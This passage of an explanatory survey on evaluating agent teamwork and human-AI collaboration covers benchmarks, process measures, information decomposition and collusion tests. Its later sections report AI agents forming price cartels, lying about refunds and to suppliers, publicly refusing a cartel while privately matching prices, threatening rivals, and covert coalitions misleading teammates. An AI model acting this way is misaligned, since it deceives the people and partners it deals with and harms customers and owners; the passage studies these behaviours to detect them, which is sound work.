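An AI's solo score is also a poor guide to how well people will do with it. *ChatBench* (Chang, 2025) collected answers to 396 questions from two models alone, from people alone and from people using the models. The models' solo accuracy did not predict people's accuracy when using them, and the differences between the two varied across mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. A tester therefore can't use the solo scores of people and models in place of a test of the two together.

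#### Ranking agents when their partners differ

The same idea can produce a fairer ranking of agents. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, had 93 workers complete 386 sessions on tasks from their own occupations, each time with one of five agents. They split each result into three parts:

- score = agent's skill + person's skill + chance

Suppose one worker scores 85 with agent A and 80 with agent B, a second scores 55 with A, and a third scores 82 with B. Agent A averages 70 and agent B averages 81. But the only worker who used both did better with A, so A's low average may be due to the second worker. The method can adjust for differences between workers only if enough people work with more than one agent. It also assumes that a skilled person gains the same advantage with every agent, so it misses cases where someone works especially well with one of them.

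Claude Code ranked first among the three command-line agents when working with people, although Codex did better when the agents worked alone. Claude Cowork ranked above Claude Code despite using the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), which suggests that its simpler interface helped. Workers with more practical experience with language models tended to do better, but the correlation was only about 0.3.

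Two of the five ranked agents, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, also did the grading. Models can favour their own work, which might have helped Claude and Gemini against Codex. Codex led in Shao and colleagues' own solo test, which counts against this explanation if the same graders scored both tests. Regrading the sessions with judges unrelated to any of the five agents would show whether favouritism affected the ranking.

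### Real and simulated users

Shao and colleagues paid workers $20 per task, or about $7,700 for 386 sessions. Many testers instead have a language model play the user, as Pan and colleagues did in their negotiations. This lets them run thousands of conversations cheaply, but Shao and colleagues cite research showing that simulated users are too cooperative, too similar in style and rarely frustrated in a realistic way.

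This is probably because developers train language models to be helpful, clear and patient, and a model playing a customer keeps many of those habits. Its instructions usually state the customer's goal, so it can describe the goal fully and answer any question about it, whereas real people often work out what they want as they go. It also loses nothing if the agent wastes its time. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* adds that simulated people probably show less fatigue, emotion, bias and variety than real people.

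An agreeable simulated user can hide an agent's faults. For example, an agent that never asks questions may do well with a user who volunteers every detail, but badly with one who writes one vague line and expects the agent to ask. Telling the simulated user to be vague or impatient makes the test harder, but not necessarily more realistic.

A better approach is to fit the simulator to real behaviour. Chang trained one on some of the 7,336 real conversations in ChatBench, and the correlation between its estimates and people's accuracy on new questions rose by more than 20 points. Testers can also run a few agents with both real and simulated users and check whether the agents rank in the same order. If they don't, adding more simulated conversations will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

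Small studies with real people can still help researchers decide what to simulate. In *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a classic experiment on remote teamwork so that one person worked with five agents. Changing how the participants could communicate changed how often they negotiated, how well the team did and how much people trusted the agents. The study shows that the platform can detect such differences, but with only 16 participants it can't show how large they are in general.

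### What it is like to work with the agent

*CollabBench* tries to measure the social side of working with an agent, which game scores leave out. It pairs agents with simulated players in two games, one about fetching household objects and the other about cooking. It gives the players high, medium or low levels of five standard personality traits, such as openness, and uses a judge model to remove players whose reasoning or actions don't fit their profiles. Varying the personalities addresses the problem that simulated users are too similar, but a player who consistently fits a written profile may still not behave like a real person.

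Teams with varied partners did worse at both games than teams with standard partners. They needed 9.3% more steps to fetch the objects and scored 23.1% lower at cooking.

The benchmark scores efficiency and the partner's experience separately. For the experience score, a judge model rates the agent's helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy. In one example, a player called Bob is anxious about choosing the wrong room. An efficient agent just tells him where to search, while a more considerate one acknowledges his anxiety, suggests the kitchen and promises to keep him informed.

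The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for both the game result and this kind of consideration. Its efficiency rose by 19.5% and its ratings for the partner's experience by 24.4%. Without the reward for consideration, agents communicated less and went back to playing as if they were alone.

The rise in ratings is only moderate evidence that partners would be happier, because a model trained on such rewards may learn phrases that a judge likes. For example, a judge may like "I completely understand your anxiety", but some people would find it irritating if an agent kept repeating it. *CollabBench* therefore also includes a study with real users, who found the agents trained with the extra reward more helpful, trustworthy and empathetic. This result is more persuasive than the ratings. A longer study could check whether people still feel that way after a week, and whether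 they trust the agent when it's wrong.

### The case for testing AI with people

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* argues that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so if most benchmarks test whether an AI can do a job instead of a person, developers will build replacements for people and neglect skills such as asking good questions, expressing uncertainty and helping someone learn. It proposes measuring how much more a person can achieve with the AI. Tests would cover the quality of the work, the person's experience (including workload, sense of control and learning) and how smoothly the two work together.

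Solo tests are still useful. A self-driving car, for example, has to drive safely by itself, even though its passengers, other drivers and remote operators all affect the outcome. The paper recommends three stages: cheap solo tests to screen for basic ability, tests with simulated people to try out designs quickly, and tests with real people before deployment or when setting a baseline in a new field. Few versions of a model would reach the last stage, which answers much of the objection that human studies are slow and expensive.

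People also vary, which makes results noisier and harder to repeat. Testing the same person under several conditions reduces this problem, since each person serves as their own baseline. But people learn from one condition to the next, so researchers need to randomize the order.

It's less clear that team benchmarks would steer developers away from replacing people. An AI that does all the work while the person clicks "accept" can raise the team's score far above what the person achieves alone, so a benchmark that rewards only that gain would favour the replacement the paper argues against. Also testing the AI alone would show that the person added nothing, and retesting the person alone afterwards would show whether they had learned from the AI or lost some skill.

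## Finding out how a group reached its result

Process measures record how a group worked, for example who edited which file, which facts came up in discussion and whether agents kept their promises. The result alone may not show this. A person who only clicks "accept" on an AI's draft can end up with the same team score as a person who corrects it. Similarly, two groups of agents may both finish a program, one by building on each other's code and the other by splitting the work and never looking at each other's parts. The difference matters when a job can't be split easily into separate parts.

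### Merged changes and shared files

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. Anthropic tested five Claude models with three prompts. One told agents to form teams, another prescribed the teams (programmers, artistic directors, play testers), and the third put a "CEO" agent in charge.

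The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds unsuited to people. Scoring only the games would have revealed little about how the models differed, but two process measures clearly distinguished them.

The merge rate is the share of proposed changes that end up in the main version of the program. Code sharing is, for one agent and one file, the share of the file that other agents wrote. Here is an invented file of 100 lines:

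| Agent | Lines written | Code sharing for this file |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| B | 15 | 85/100 = 0.85 |
| C | 5 | 95/100 = 0.95 |

An agent's overall score is the average of its scores for each file, weighted by the share of the file that it wrote. If B also wrote all of a second file, its score for that file is 0 and its overall score is (0.15 × 0.85 + 1 × 0) / (0.15 + 1) = 0.11. The weights are shares, not numbers of lines, so the size of the second file makes no difference, and even a ten-line file would make B appear to work mostly alone.

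Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, especially in large groups. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, many of which conflicted and were abandoned. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because the typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only agents running Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, and even their sharing was low in absolute terms.

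A merge rate doesn't show whether agents avoided working on the same files, because changes to separate files rarely conflict. Four agents that each work in a private file and four that each write a quarter of every file might both merge 36 of 40 changes, a rate of 90%. Code sharing would be 0 in the first group and 0.75 in the second.

Low code sharing isn't necessarily a fault, though. Programmers often divide a program into parts with clear boundaries so that they don't have to edit the same files, and code in one file can depend heavily on code in another. The measure would miss that kind of cooperation. Anthropic's results also don't show that sharing files helps, since Sonnet 5's groups made poor games too. Checking whether the separately written parts work together would help distinguish a sensible division of labour from avoidance.

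### When the deciding facts are scattered

In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study discussions between people. An invented version has four agents choosing between two job candidates:

| | Strengths all four know | Strengths only one agent knows | Strengths each agent sees | Strengths the group knows |
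|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate X | 1 | 4 (one per agent) | 2 | **5** |
| Candidate Y | 3 | 0 | **3** | 3 |

If all strengths count equally, every agent starts out preferring Y, even though X is better. The agents have to share at least three of the four private facts before X is ahead, because sharing two would only produce a tie.

People are bad at pooling what each of them knows. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a way to manage discussions between agents, cites a meta-analysis in which groups spent much more time discussing facts that every member knew than facts that only one member knew. These groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) adds that people tend to share facts that support the option they already favour. In the example, this tendency would keep the facts about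 X hidden.

Anthropic ran such tasks with groups of four agents, which discussed a decision about hiring, investment or property and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, the right option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the coordination gap was about 15 percentage points for Mythos 5 and at least 60 for the others.

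If a majority means at least three votes out of four, agents choosing between the two options at random would reach a correct majority 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time, rather than 50%. Some of the weaker models therefore scored close to chance and others scored below it, as one would expect of agents that follow the misleading common facts.

The solo baseline measures how much the group lost. A tester also needs the agents' votes from before the discussion to find out whether talking helped. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) controls this starting point by giving between none and three of its five agents enough information to begin with the right answer. With three, a majority is right before the discussion starts, so talking can only make the decision worse. Averaging these cases with harder ones would hide the effect of discussion.

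A wrong vote could mean that agents kept their facts to themselves, or that they shared them and nobody changed their mind. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, a set of four classic teamwork experiments rebuilt for agents, recorded measures that help to tell these apart. Their hidden-profile groups had three agents:

| Model | Messages with a key private fact | Agents that changed their vote | Final votes for the right candidate |
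|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6 | 9% | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 33% | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 13% | 67% | 0% |

Claude agents mentioned the key facts more often than Qwen agents did, but none voted for the right candidate. This suggests that they failed to act on the facts rather than to share them. The evidence is weak, because every vote figure is a multiple of one third and so may come from a single group of three agents.

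The measure of mentions is also crude. A program counts a message if it names the right candidate and matches one of seven patterns for the private facts. Ten messages that repeat one fact therefore score higher than a discussion that mentions three different facts once each. Counting how many different private facts came up would be closer to what the group needs.

### Trusting an unreliable source

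An agent that learns to take seriously what only one other agent reports may become easy to fool. Anthropic tested for this with a listener agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted "scouts" reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

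The score compares the listener with a policy that trusts every report and with one that has perfect knowledge of who is lying:

- share of the gap recovered = (listener − trusting policy) / (perfect policy − trusting policy)

If the trusting policy gets 60% of decisions right, the perfect one gets 90% and the listener gets 81%, the listener has recovered 21 of the 30 percentage points between the two policies, or 70% of the gap. Plain accuracy would have been harder to interpret, since 81% could be excellent or poor depending on how much damage the lies could do. Newer models generally recovered more of the gap. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

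Anthropic describes the two tests as opposites in one respect, because agents do worse on the scout test if they trust too much and worse on the hidden-profile test if they trust too little. A generally suspicious model would score higher on the first and lower on the second, so it makes sense to run both on the same model. An agent could still do well on both by checking facts against other facts rather than against the popular view, because the liar's reports contradict what other scouts say, while a private fact in a hidden profile contradicts only the conclusion the others have reached. Asking the listener at the end which scout it distrusted would show whether it had found the liar or had made good decisions for some other reason.

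### What agents do, think and say

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, compare an agent's actions with its reasons and its messages. They tested 11 language models and 50 people on 24 mixed-motive games, from a single prisoner's dilemma to poker and Werewolf, a game in which some players have hidden roles. Each player gets three scores out of 100:

- **Does:** fixed rules score the moves and results, such as payoffs, cooperation and retaliation.
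- **Thinks:** a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the reasons the player gives for each move, including its motives and its view of the opponent.
- **Says:** a judge model sorts each message into one of 15 types, such as promise, threat or concession. The score also takes into account whether actions follow words.

In one game, Kimi K2 Thinking played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.1, and both had information about when the game would end. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last.

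| Rounds | Cooperative behaviour | Concern for both sides in its reasoning | Self-interest in its reasoning | Friendly tone | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

The agent cooperated in every round but the last, for a cooperation rate of 90%. But from round 4 self-interest was more prominent in its reasoning, and its messages stayed friendly while committing to less and less. This illustrates the drift, but one game isn't enough evidence that such a drift predicts betrayal. A tester would have to check, over many games, whether agents with high self-interest scores in round 9 defect in round 10 more often than agents with low scores.

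Some of this analysis doesn't require judging an agent's motives. In another example, an agent promised in round 9, "I will keep cooperating to the end", and defected in round 10. Researchers can find broken promises like this by comparing messages with moves, as CooperBench's researchers did when they read failed runs. Broken promises are also firmer evidence than an agent's stated reasons, which may not have caused its move. Xie and colleagues accept this and interpret the "thinks" score only as the quality of the stated reasoning.

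#### Three equal scores are not the same as honesty

Xie and colleagues summarise the comparison with the standard deviation of the three scores, which is low when the scores are close together. In a simplified poker game, GPT-5 pro scored 88 for what it did, 92 for what it thought and 60 for what it said. The mean is 80, so the standard deviation is √((8² + 12² + 20²) / 3), or about 14 points. Several reasoning models had this pattern of strong reasoning and weak communication. The pattern held when a different model was the judge, and the judge's scores agreed well with those of three experts on a sample of 200 episodes.

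The paper's other main finding, that people are much more consistent than models across the three scores, depends on how the scores are averaged. In the poker game, the standard deviation across the three scores is 1.6 points for people and 6.0 for GPT-5.1, which fits the finding. But when each score is first averaged over the six hardest games, people get 81, 78 and 85 and GPT-5.1 gets 86, 86 and 84, so the standard deviation is 2.9 points for people and only 1.1 for GPT-5.1. Averaging the scores first cancels differences in opposite directions, so it's better to calculate the standard deviation for each game or episode and then average the results.

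A small spread means only that a player did about equally well on three scales. A player could score 85 on each of them, for effective play, careful reasoning and skilful messages, while misleading its opponent. The rate of kept promises measures honesty more directly.

### Asking agents what they understand

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure whether agents share an understanding of their task. After every action, they asked each agent what the situation was, what its partners were trying to do and what it planned to do next. From the answers, they derived how confident each agent was that it understood the task and how similar the agents' answers were in meaning.

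In three of the four experiments, agents agreed least about their partners' intentions, though sometimes only by a little. They agreed least overall in the Map Task, where one agent describes a route and another, with a different map, draws it. Both results are plausible, because intentions are harder to observe than the state of a task, and the different maps give the agents less in common.

High agreement doesn't mean that agents are cooperating. In DayTrader, agents invest either privately or in a group fund that earns more but is shared equally. These results are for agents that had received advice based on research into human teamwork:

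| Model | Cooperation, groups of 3 | Cooperation, groups of 9 | Confidence, groups of 3 | Confidence, groups of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 | 83% | 13% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.6 | 57% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Cooperation fell for every model in the larger groups, but confidence stayed the same or rose. The agents' answers also tended to become more alike as groups grew. In the logs, the agents agreed that it was safer to invest privately because others might not contribute, and this shared understanding led them to defect.

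Agents may also give similar answers for reasons unrelated to their interaction, since agents that run the same model often write similar text when asked the same question. Comparing agents from different sessions, which never met, would show how similar their answers tend to be without any shared work. Asking an agent about its partners after every action may also make it think about them more than it otherwise would. A few runs without these questions would show whether they change the results.

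Watching for corrections is less intrusive. When the agent giving directions in the Map Task could see its partner's drawing, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98, and the share of drawing actions that corrected earlier ones rose from 0% to 36%. A tester who counted every correction as a mistake would therefore have given the more accurate pair a lower score.

### Splitting information into parts

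Messages and edits don't answer the more general question of whether a group's behaviour contains anything that its members' behaviour doesn't contain separately. Information decomposition answers it numerically. It starts from mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

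For two agents, A and B, and an outcome, the method splits the information into four parts:

- both together = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic
- A alone = unique to A + redundant
- B alone = unique to B + redundant

Information is redundant if either agent alone can provide it, and synergistic if it is available only from the two together. Riedl and Weidmann looked for synergy of this kind between people and AI.

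For example, a door might have two buttons and open only if exactly one is pressed, a rule known as exclusive or. A and B each toss a coin to decide whether to press.

| A presses | B presses | Door |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Closed |
| No | Yes | Open |
| Yes | No | Open |
| Yes | Yes | Closed |

If an observer knows only that A pressed, the door is still equally likely to be open or closed. A's action alone therefore provides 0 bits, and so does B's. An observer who knows what both did can always tell whether the door is open, so the two actions together provide 1 bit. Since neither provides any information alone, the unique and redundant parts must be 0, and the whole bit is synergistic.

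If the door depends only on A's button, the whole bit of information about the door is unique to A. If B always copies A and the door opens when they press, either agent's action is enough to predict whether it opens, so the whole bit is redundant.

#### Rival definitions

The exclusive-or case is unusually easy. In general there are three equations and four unknown parts, so a tester has to add a definition of one part. Riedl and Rosas describe a common choice, which sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two agents' separate contributions.

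If the door instead opens only when both agents press, and each again decides by coin toss, it is open a quarter of the time and the uncertainty about it is 0.81 bits. Each agent alone provides 0.31 bits. Under the common definition, 0.31 bits are redundant, none are unique, and the other 0.50 are synergistic. Riedl and Rosas also work through this case with a stricter definition, which counts as synergy only what an observer could learn about the door without learning anything about either agent's button. That gives 0.31 bits of synergy, so the common definition gives 60% more for the same door and agents.

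Riedl and Rosas say that no definition is best for every purpose, and recommend naming the one used and checking the result with another. They also advise first running the whole calculation on cases with known answers, such as exclusive or, to catch programming errors.

A second obstacle is that the number of parts grows quickly with the number of agents. Two agents give 4 parts, three give 18 and four give 166, and the full calculation becomes impractical at around six agents. For larger groups, researchers usually analyse pairs or trios and combine the results, which can miss patterns that involve more agents.

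### Ten agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses this method to study groups of agents that can't talk to one another. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are.

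Ten agents that all think alike will usually fail. If the target is 137 and every agent guesses 13, the total is 130, too low. If they all then guess 14, the total is 140, too high, and the group can alternate between the two forever. It succeeds if, for example, three agents stay at 13 while seven move to 14. The agents therefore have to respond to the same feedback in different ways.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. One gave only the game's instructions, another also gave each agent a personality, and the third gave personalities and told agents to consider what the others might do. The success rates didn't differ significantly, but the groups worked differently:

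| | Instructions only | Personalities | Personalities and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable differences between agents | Fewest groups | More groups | Most groups |
| Three agents' guesses help to predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |

Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so they probably caused these differences. Someone who looked only at success would have concluded that the prompts had no effect.

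#### Why both parts were needed

To measure synergy, Riedl compared each guess with an equal share of the target (13.7 in the example) and sorted the differences into low and high. For each of the 45 pairs in a group, he calculated how well the two agents' current guesses predicted their next ones, split this information into its parts, and took the median across pairs. The outcome being predicted is the pair's next guesses, not the group's success, so the link between synergy and success needs a separate test.

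That test used only the first ten rounds. Groups stop playing once they solve the puzzle, so groups that fail have more time to develop complicated patterns, and using whole games could make synergy look harmful. About 23% of groups finished too early to be measured, and Riedl weighted the others to compensate.

Synergy and redundancy predicted success in combination (p = 0.014), but neither did alone. Each made the other's association with success about 27% stronger, measured in log-odds. Riedl interprets redundancy as a sign that agents are pursuing the same goal, and synergy as a sign that they are making different contributions to it. This fits the puzzle, since ten agents get stuck if they all only follow the feedback and have no way to find the target if they all ignore it.

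The evidence for the combination is weaker than the evidence that the prompts changed how groups worked. Riedl randomised the prompts but not synergy or redundancy, and the result comes from one model and one task. He also tested whether the prompt about other agents raised success by increasing synergy. The estimated effect was 3.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero.

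#### What a synergy score can hide

Measured synergy depends on how the data are analyzed. Short games inflate the estimates, so Riedl compared them with data shuffled to remove any real coordination between agents. He also repeated the analysis with three categories of guess instead of two. After he removed steady trends over time, the groups with the first two prompts showed synergy, but those told to think about others didn't. When he instead removed what agents following a simple search rule would have done, only the groups told to think about others showed it. Riedl reasonably prefers the second correction because it is closer to the task, but a tester who reported only the first could have reached the opposite conclusion.

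Agents can also take on distinct roles that don help their group succeed. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, agents differed in stable ways in at least 80% of groups under every prompt, but no prompt led more than 14% of groups to succeed. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents succeeded 71% of the time when told to think about others, compared with 75% when given only personalities. For Qwen3, the figures were 58% and 71%. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others might be doing.

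The door with two buttons is the simplest example of the same problem. Two agents that each toss a coin to decide whether to press have the maximum synergy of 1 bit, but they open the door only half the time. If they agree that A will always press and B never will, the door opens every time. The outcome is then certain, so every part of the decomposition, including the synergy, is 0, and a tester who ranked the pairs by synergy would put the coin-tossers first.

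## Testing for collusion

Two sellers that charge the same high price may have agreed on it, learned separately that a lower price provokes retaliation, or made the same mistake. A tester can't distinguish these explanations from prices alone, and reading only the sellers' messages can make ordinary teamwork look like a conspiracy. To tell these cases apart, the tester can check who loses and change the situation to see how the sellers respond.

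| | Ordinary teamwork | Similar choices made independently | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses | Nobody | Possibly customers | Customers, other team members or the owner |
| The tester removes the private channel | The shared work suffers | Nothing changes | The gains shrink, unless public prices can replace the channel |
| The tester makes one participant break ranks | The others adapt to get the work done | The others do whatever suits them best | The others punish it |

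### How far prices are above the competitive level

Suppose two shops sell similar drinks that cost them $1 each. A shop's weekly sales are 120 − 80 × its own price + 60 × the other shop's price, with prices in dollars.

| Both shops charge | Sales per shop | Profit per shop | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (competitive) | 80 | $80 | 0 |
| $2.50 | 70 | $105 | 0.56 |
| $3.00 | 60 | $120 | 0.89 |
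| $3.50 (joint monopoly) | 50 | $125 | 1 |
| $4.00 | 40 | $120 | 0.89 |

At $2.00, neither shop can earn more by changing only its own price, so this is the game's Nash equilibrium. A single owner of both shops would charge $3.50. The index places the observed profit between these two benchmarks:

- collusion index = (observed − competitive) / (monopoly − competitive)

At $3.00, it is (120 − 80) / (125 − 80) = 0.89.

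The index is the same at $3.00 and $4.00, although two shops charging $4.00 would both gain from a lower price, so it's worth reporting prices too. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a pilot with two GPT-6-Luna sellers in which the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. New sellers opened above the monopoly price, near the highest price they had been shown. When Cahyono replaced one or both members of a colluding pair with new sellers, the collusion mostly ended because prices went up, so customers did not benefit.

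A high index shows that sellers earn as much as a cartel would, but not how they came to do so.

### Making one seller cut its price

If both shops charge $3.00, shop A could cut its price to $2.50, sell 100 drinks and earn $150 instead of $120. A shop that understands this will keep charging $3.00 only if it expects to lose more later than it gains from the cut. The price-cut test checks whether that expectation is correct. The tester overrides A's price for one week, then lets both shops choose freely again. Overriding the price is better than telling A to cut it, because an instruction could also change what A does afterwards.

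| Week | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $120 | $120 |
| 2 (forced cut) | **$2.50** | $3.00 | $150 | $60 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $80 | $80 |
| 4 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $105 | $105 |
| 5 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $120 | $120 |

A earns $455 from week 2 to week 5, but would have earned $480 if it had never cut its price. The punishment makes the cut unprofitable, which deters cartel members from cutting prices.

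If B instead stays at $3.00, A can go on earning $150 a week, and nothing is holding the price up except perhaps B's inattention. If B just picks its most profitable price each week, it will charge about $2.19 against A's $2.50. If A does the same, ordinary competition will bring prices down towards $2.00, where they will stay. The return to $3.00 is as important a sign of collusion as the cut, because a shop that cared only about this week's profit would never go back to $3.00. It could earn more by charging about $2.40 while A charges $3.00.

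The test became well known through work on Q-learning, in which simple programs learn by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) found that such programs learned to charge high prices without communicating. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rivals punished it by cutting theirs, and prices then gradually returned to the high level. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that sellers run by language models also charged high prices, and that innocuous phrases in the prompt changed how high the prices went. Both studies used systems that are now obsolete, but their methods are still useful.

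### Sellers with and without a private channel

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost at once. In round 1, one agent pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

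Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents. They still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public price board. Anthropic also calls this collusion.

The evidence is stronger for the version with a channel, because the messages show an agreement to keep prices up. Matching prices are harder to interpret, because competition also leads to identical prices, just above cost, when buyers simply choose the cheapest of several identical goods. The agents' wholesale price was 10, so a shared price of 10.01 would suggest competition, while 15 would not. Copies of one model may also arrive at the same price because they reason alike. Anthropic didn't publish the prices or profits needed to calculate the collusion index, or a price-cut test.

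Another of Cahyono's pilots shows that identical prices aren't necessarily a sign of collusion. Five sellers and five buyers traded in an auction where the competitive price was $90. In every session, all five sellers asked the same price each hour, but in four of the five sessions that price was between $86.68 and $90.50, so buyers paid about the competitive price or less. Sellers whose memory Cahyono had wiped also matched the prices in the public record of trades. Each seller had only one lot to sell per hour, so it had nothing to gain by undercutting the others. A market like this can't test for collusion, because it has no competitive behaviour for collusion to replace.

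### Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation whose emails Li and colleagues classified, gives agents much more freedom. They can email each other, trade and transfer money over a simulated year. The company Andon Labs scores them on their final bank balance. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but not which model ran which machine, because the agents had human names.

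The results have changed from one version of Claude to the next, and not always in the same direction. The table combines Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Formed cartels | Lied about paying refunds, used control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices |
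| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less frequent than in earlier models | No deception or power-seeking found |
| Claude Fable 5 | The only model to propose it in five Arena runs | Lied to a supplier, planned to make a rival dependent on it |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted a proposal in those five runs | – |

Anderson writes that Anthropic traced the earlier misconduct to business-specific training and to training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents, and left both out of Opus 4.8's training. In one run, Opus 4.8 wondered whether another agent might report it for collusion, then agreed to a deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Anderson's claim that the behaviours "disappeared" after the change in training is therefore too strong for price-fixing.

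Opus 4.8 was also a worse shopkeeper than Opus 4.7; for example, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. Some of the drop in price-fixing could therefore reflect weaker business skills. The opponents also differed between rounds, which matters because Opus 4.8 accepted proposals from Fable 5 that it might not have made itself. Running each new version against the same opponents would remove this second problem.

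Five runs is a small sample, so Andon Labs also compared the two models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to cartels, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten, so this comparison alone is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but the extra collusion doesn't come only from writing more emails, because the share in which it tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

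#### Comparing what agents say with what they charge

A high price in the Arena isn't always a sign of collusion. Opus 4.8 priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". A price agreement would have been more profitable.

A refusal can be equally misleading. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 declined by email to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A tester who classified only the emails would have counted the refusal as good conduct.

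An agreement may also exist only in words. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a round in which the agents all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Its customers saved one cent but still paid 43% more than Sol had paid for the drink. Counting kept promises would classify this as a failed cartel, but measuring prices would show hardly any change unless the others then undercut Sol.

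TechFeed reports that Sol came first in the 24 July round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. (Opus 5's record of $11,182 comes from Vending-Bench 2, where it had no rivals.) Final balances don't show whether breaking an agreement made an agent more money, because they also depend on everything else the agents did during the year.

When another agent dropped below an agreed price, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war in which the rival "would bleed out first" and asked it to restore its prices. This was close to a natural price-cut test, and the threat shows that Opus 4.8 understood how to enforce a cartel. To find out whether it would carry out the threat, a tester would need to override a rival's price and record what Opus 4.8 charged next.

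### Coalitions inside a team

Unlike sellers, who are supposed to compete, members of a team with one shared goal are supposed to coordinate, so the tester has to look for a smaller group that benefits itself at the team's expense. *COLOSSEUM*, a framework that Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues first released in February 2026, tests for such groups in three settings: sharing out software tasks, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospitals.

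Each setting has a formula for the team's total reward and for each agent's part of it. This makes three measures possible:

- **Loss to the whole group:** the best possible total minus the actual total. A normal run can replace the best possible total when nobody can calculate it.
- **An agent's regret:** how much more that agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same.
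- **Coalition advantage:** the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected coalition.

In this invented example, A and B share a private channel, and the same team earned 36 without one.

| Agent | Reward | Best available reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (private channel) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B (private channel) | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 5 |
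| **Total** | **30** | | |

The group lost 36 − 30 = 6, and the coalition's advantage is (3 + 5)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 3.5. D might have missed a good task because A falsely told D that someone had already taken it.

Neither number is enough by itself to detect collusion. In the hospital setting, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage when told to act covertly, but the loss to the whole group stayed about the same as in an honest team. Regret can also miss collusion. If A and B take the best tasks first and a second claim on a task brings a heavy penalty, C and D may have nothing better left to choose. Their regret is then 0, and the coalition appears to have no advantage.

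#### Why messages and actions disagree

Nakamura and colleagues also had a judge model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5. With both kinds of evidence, a tester can sort the outcomes:
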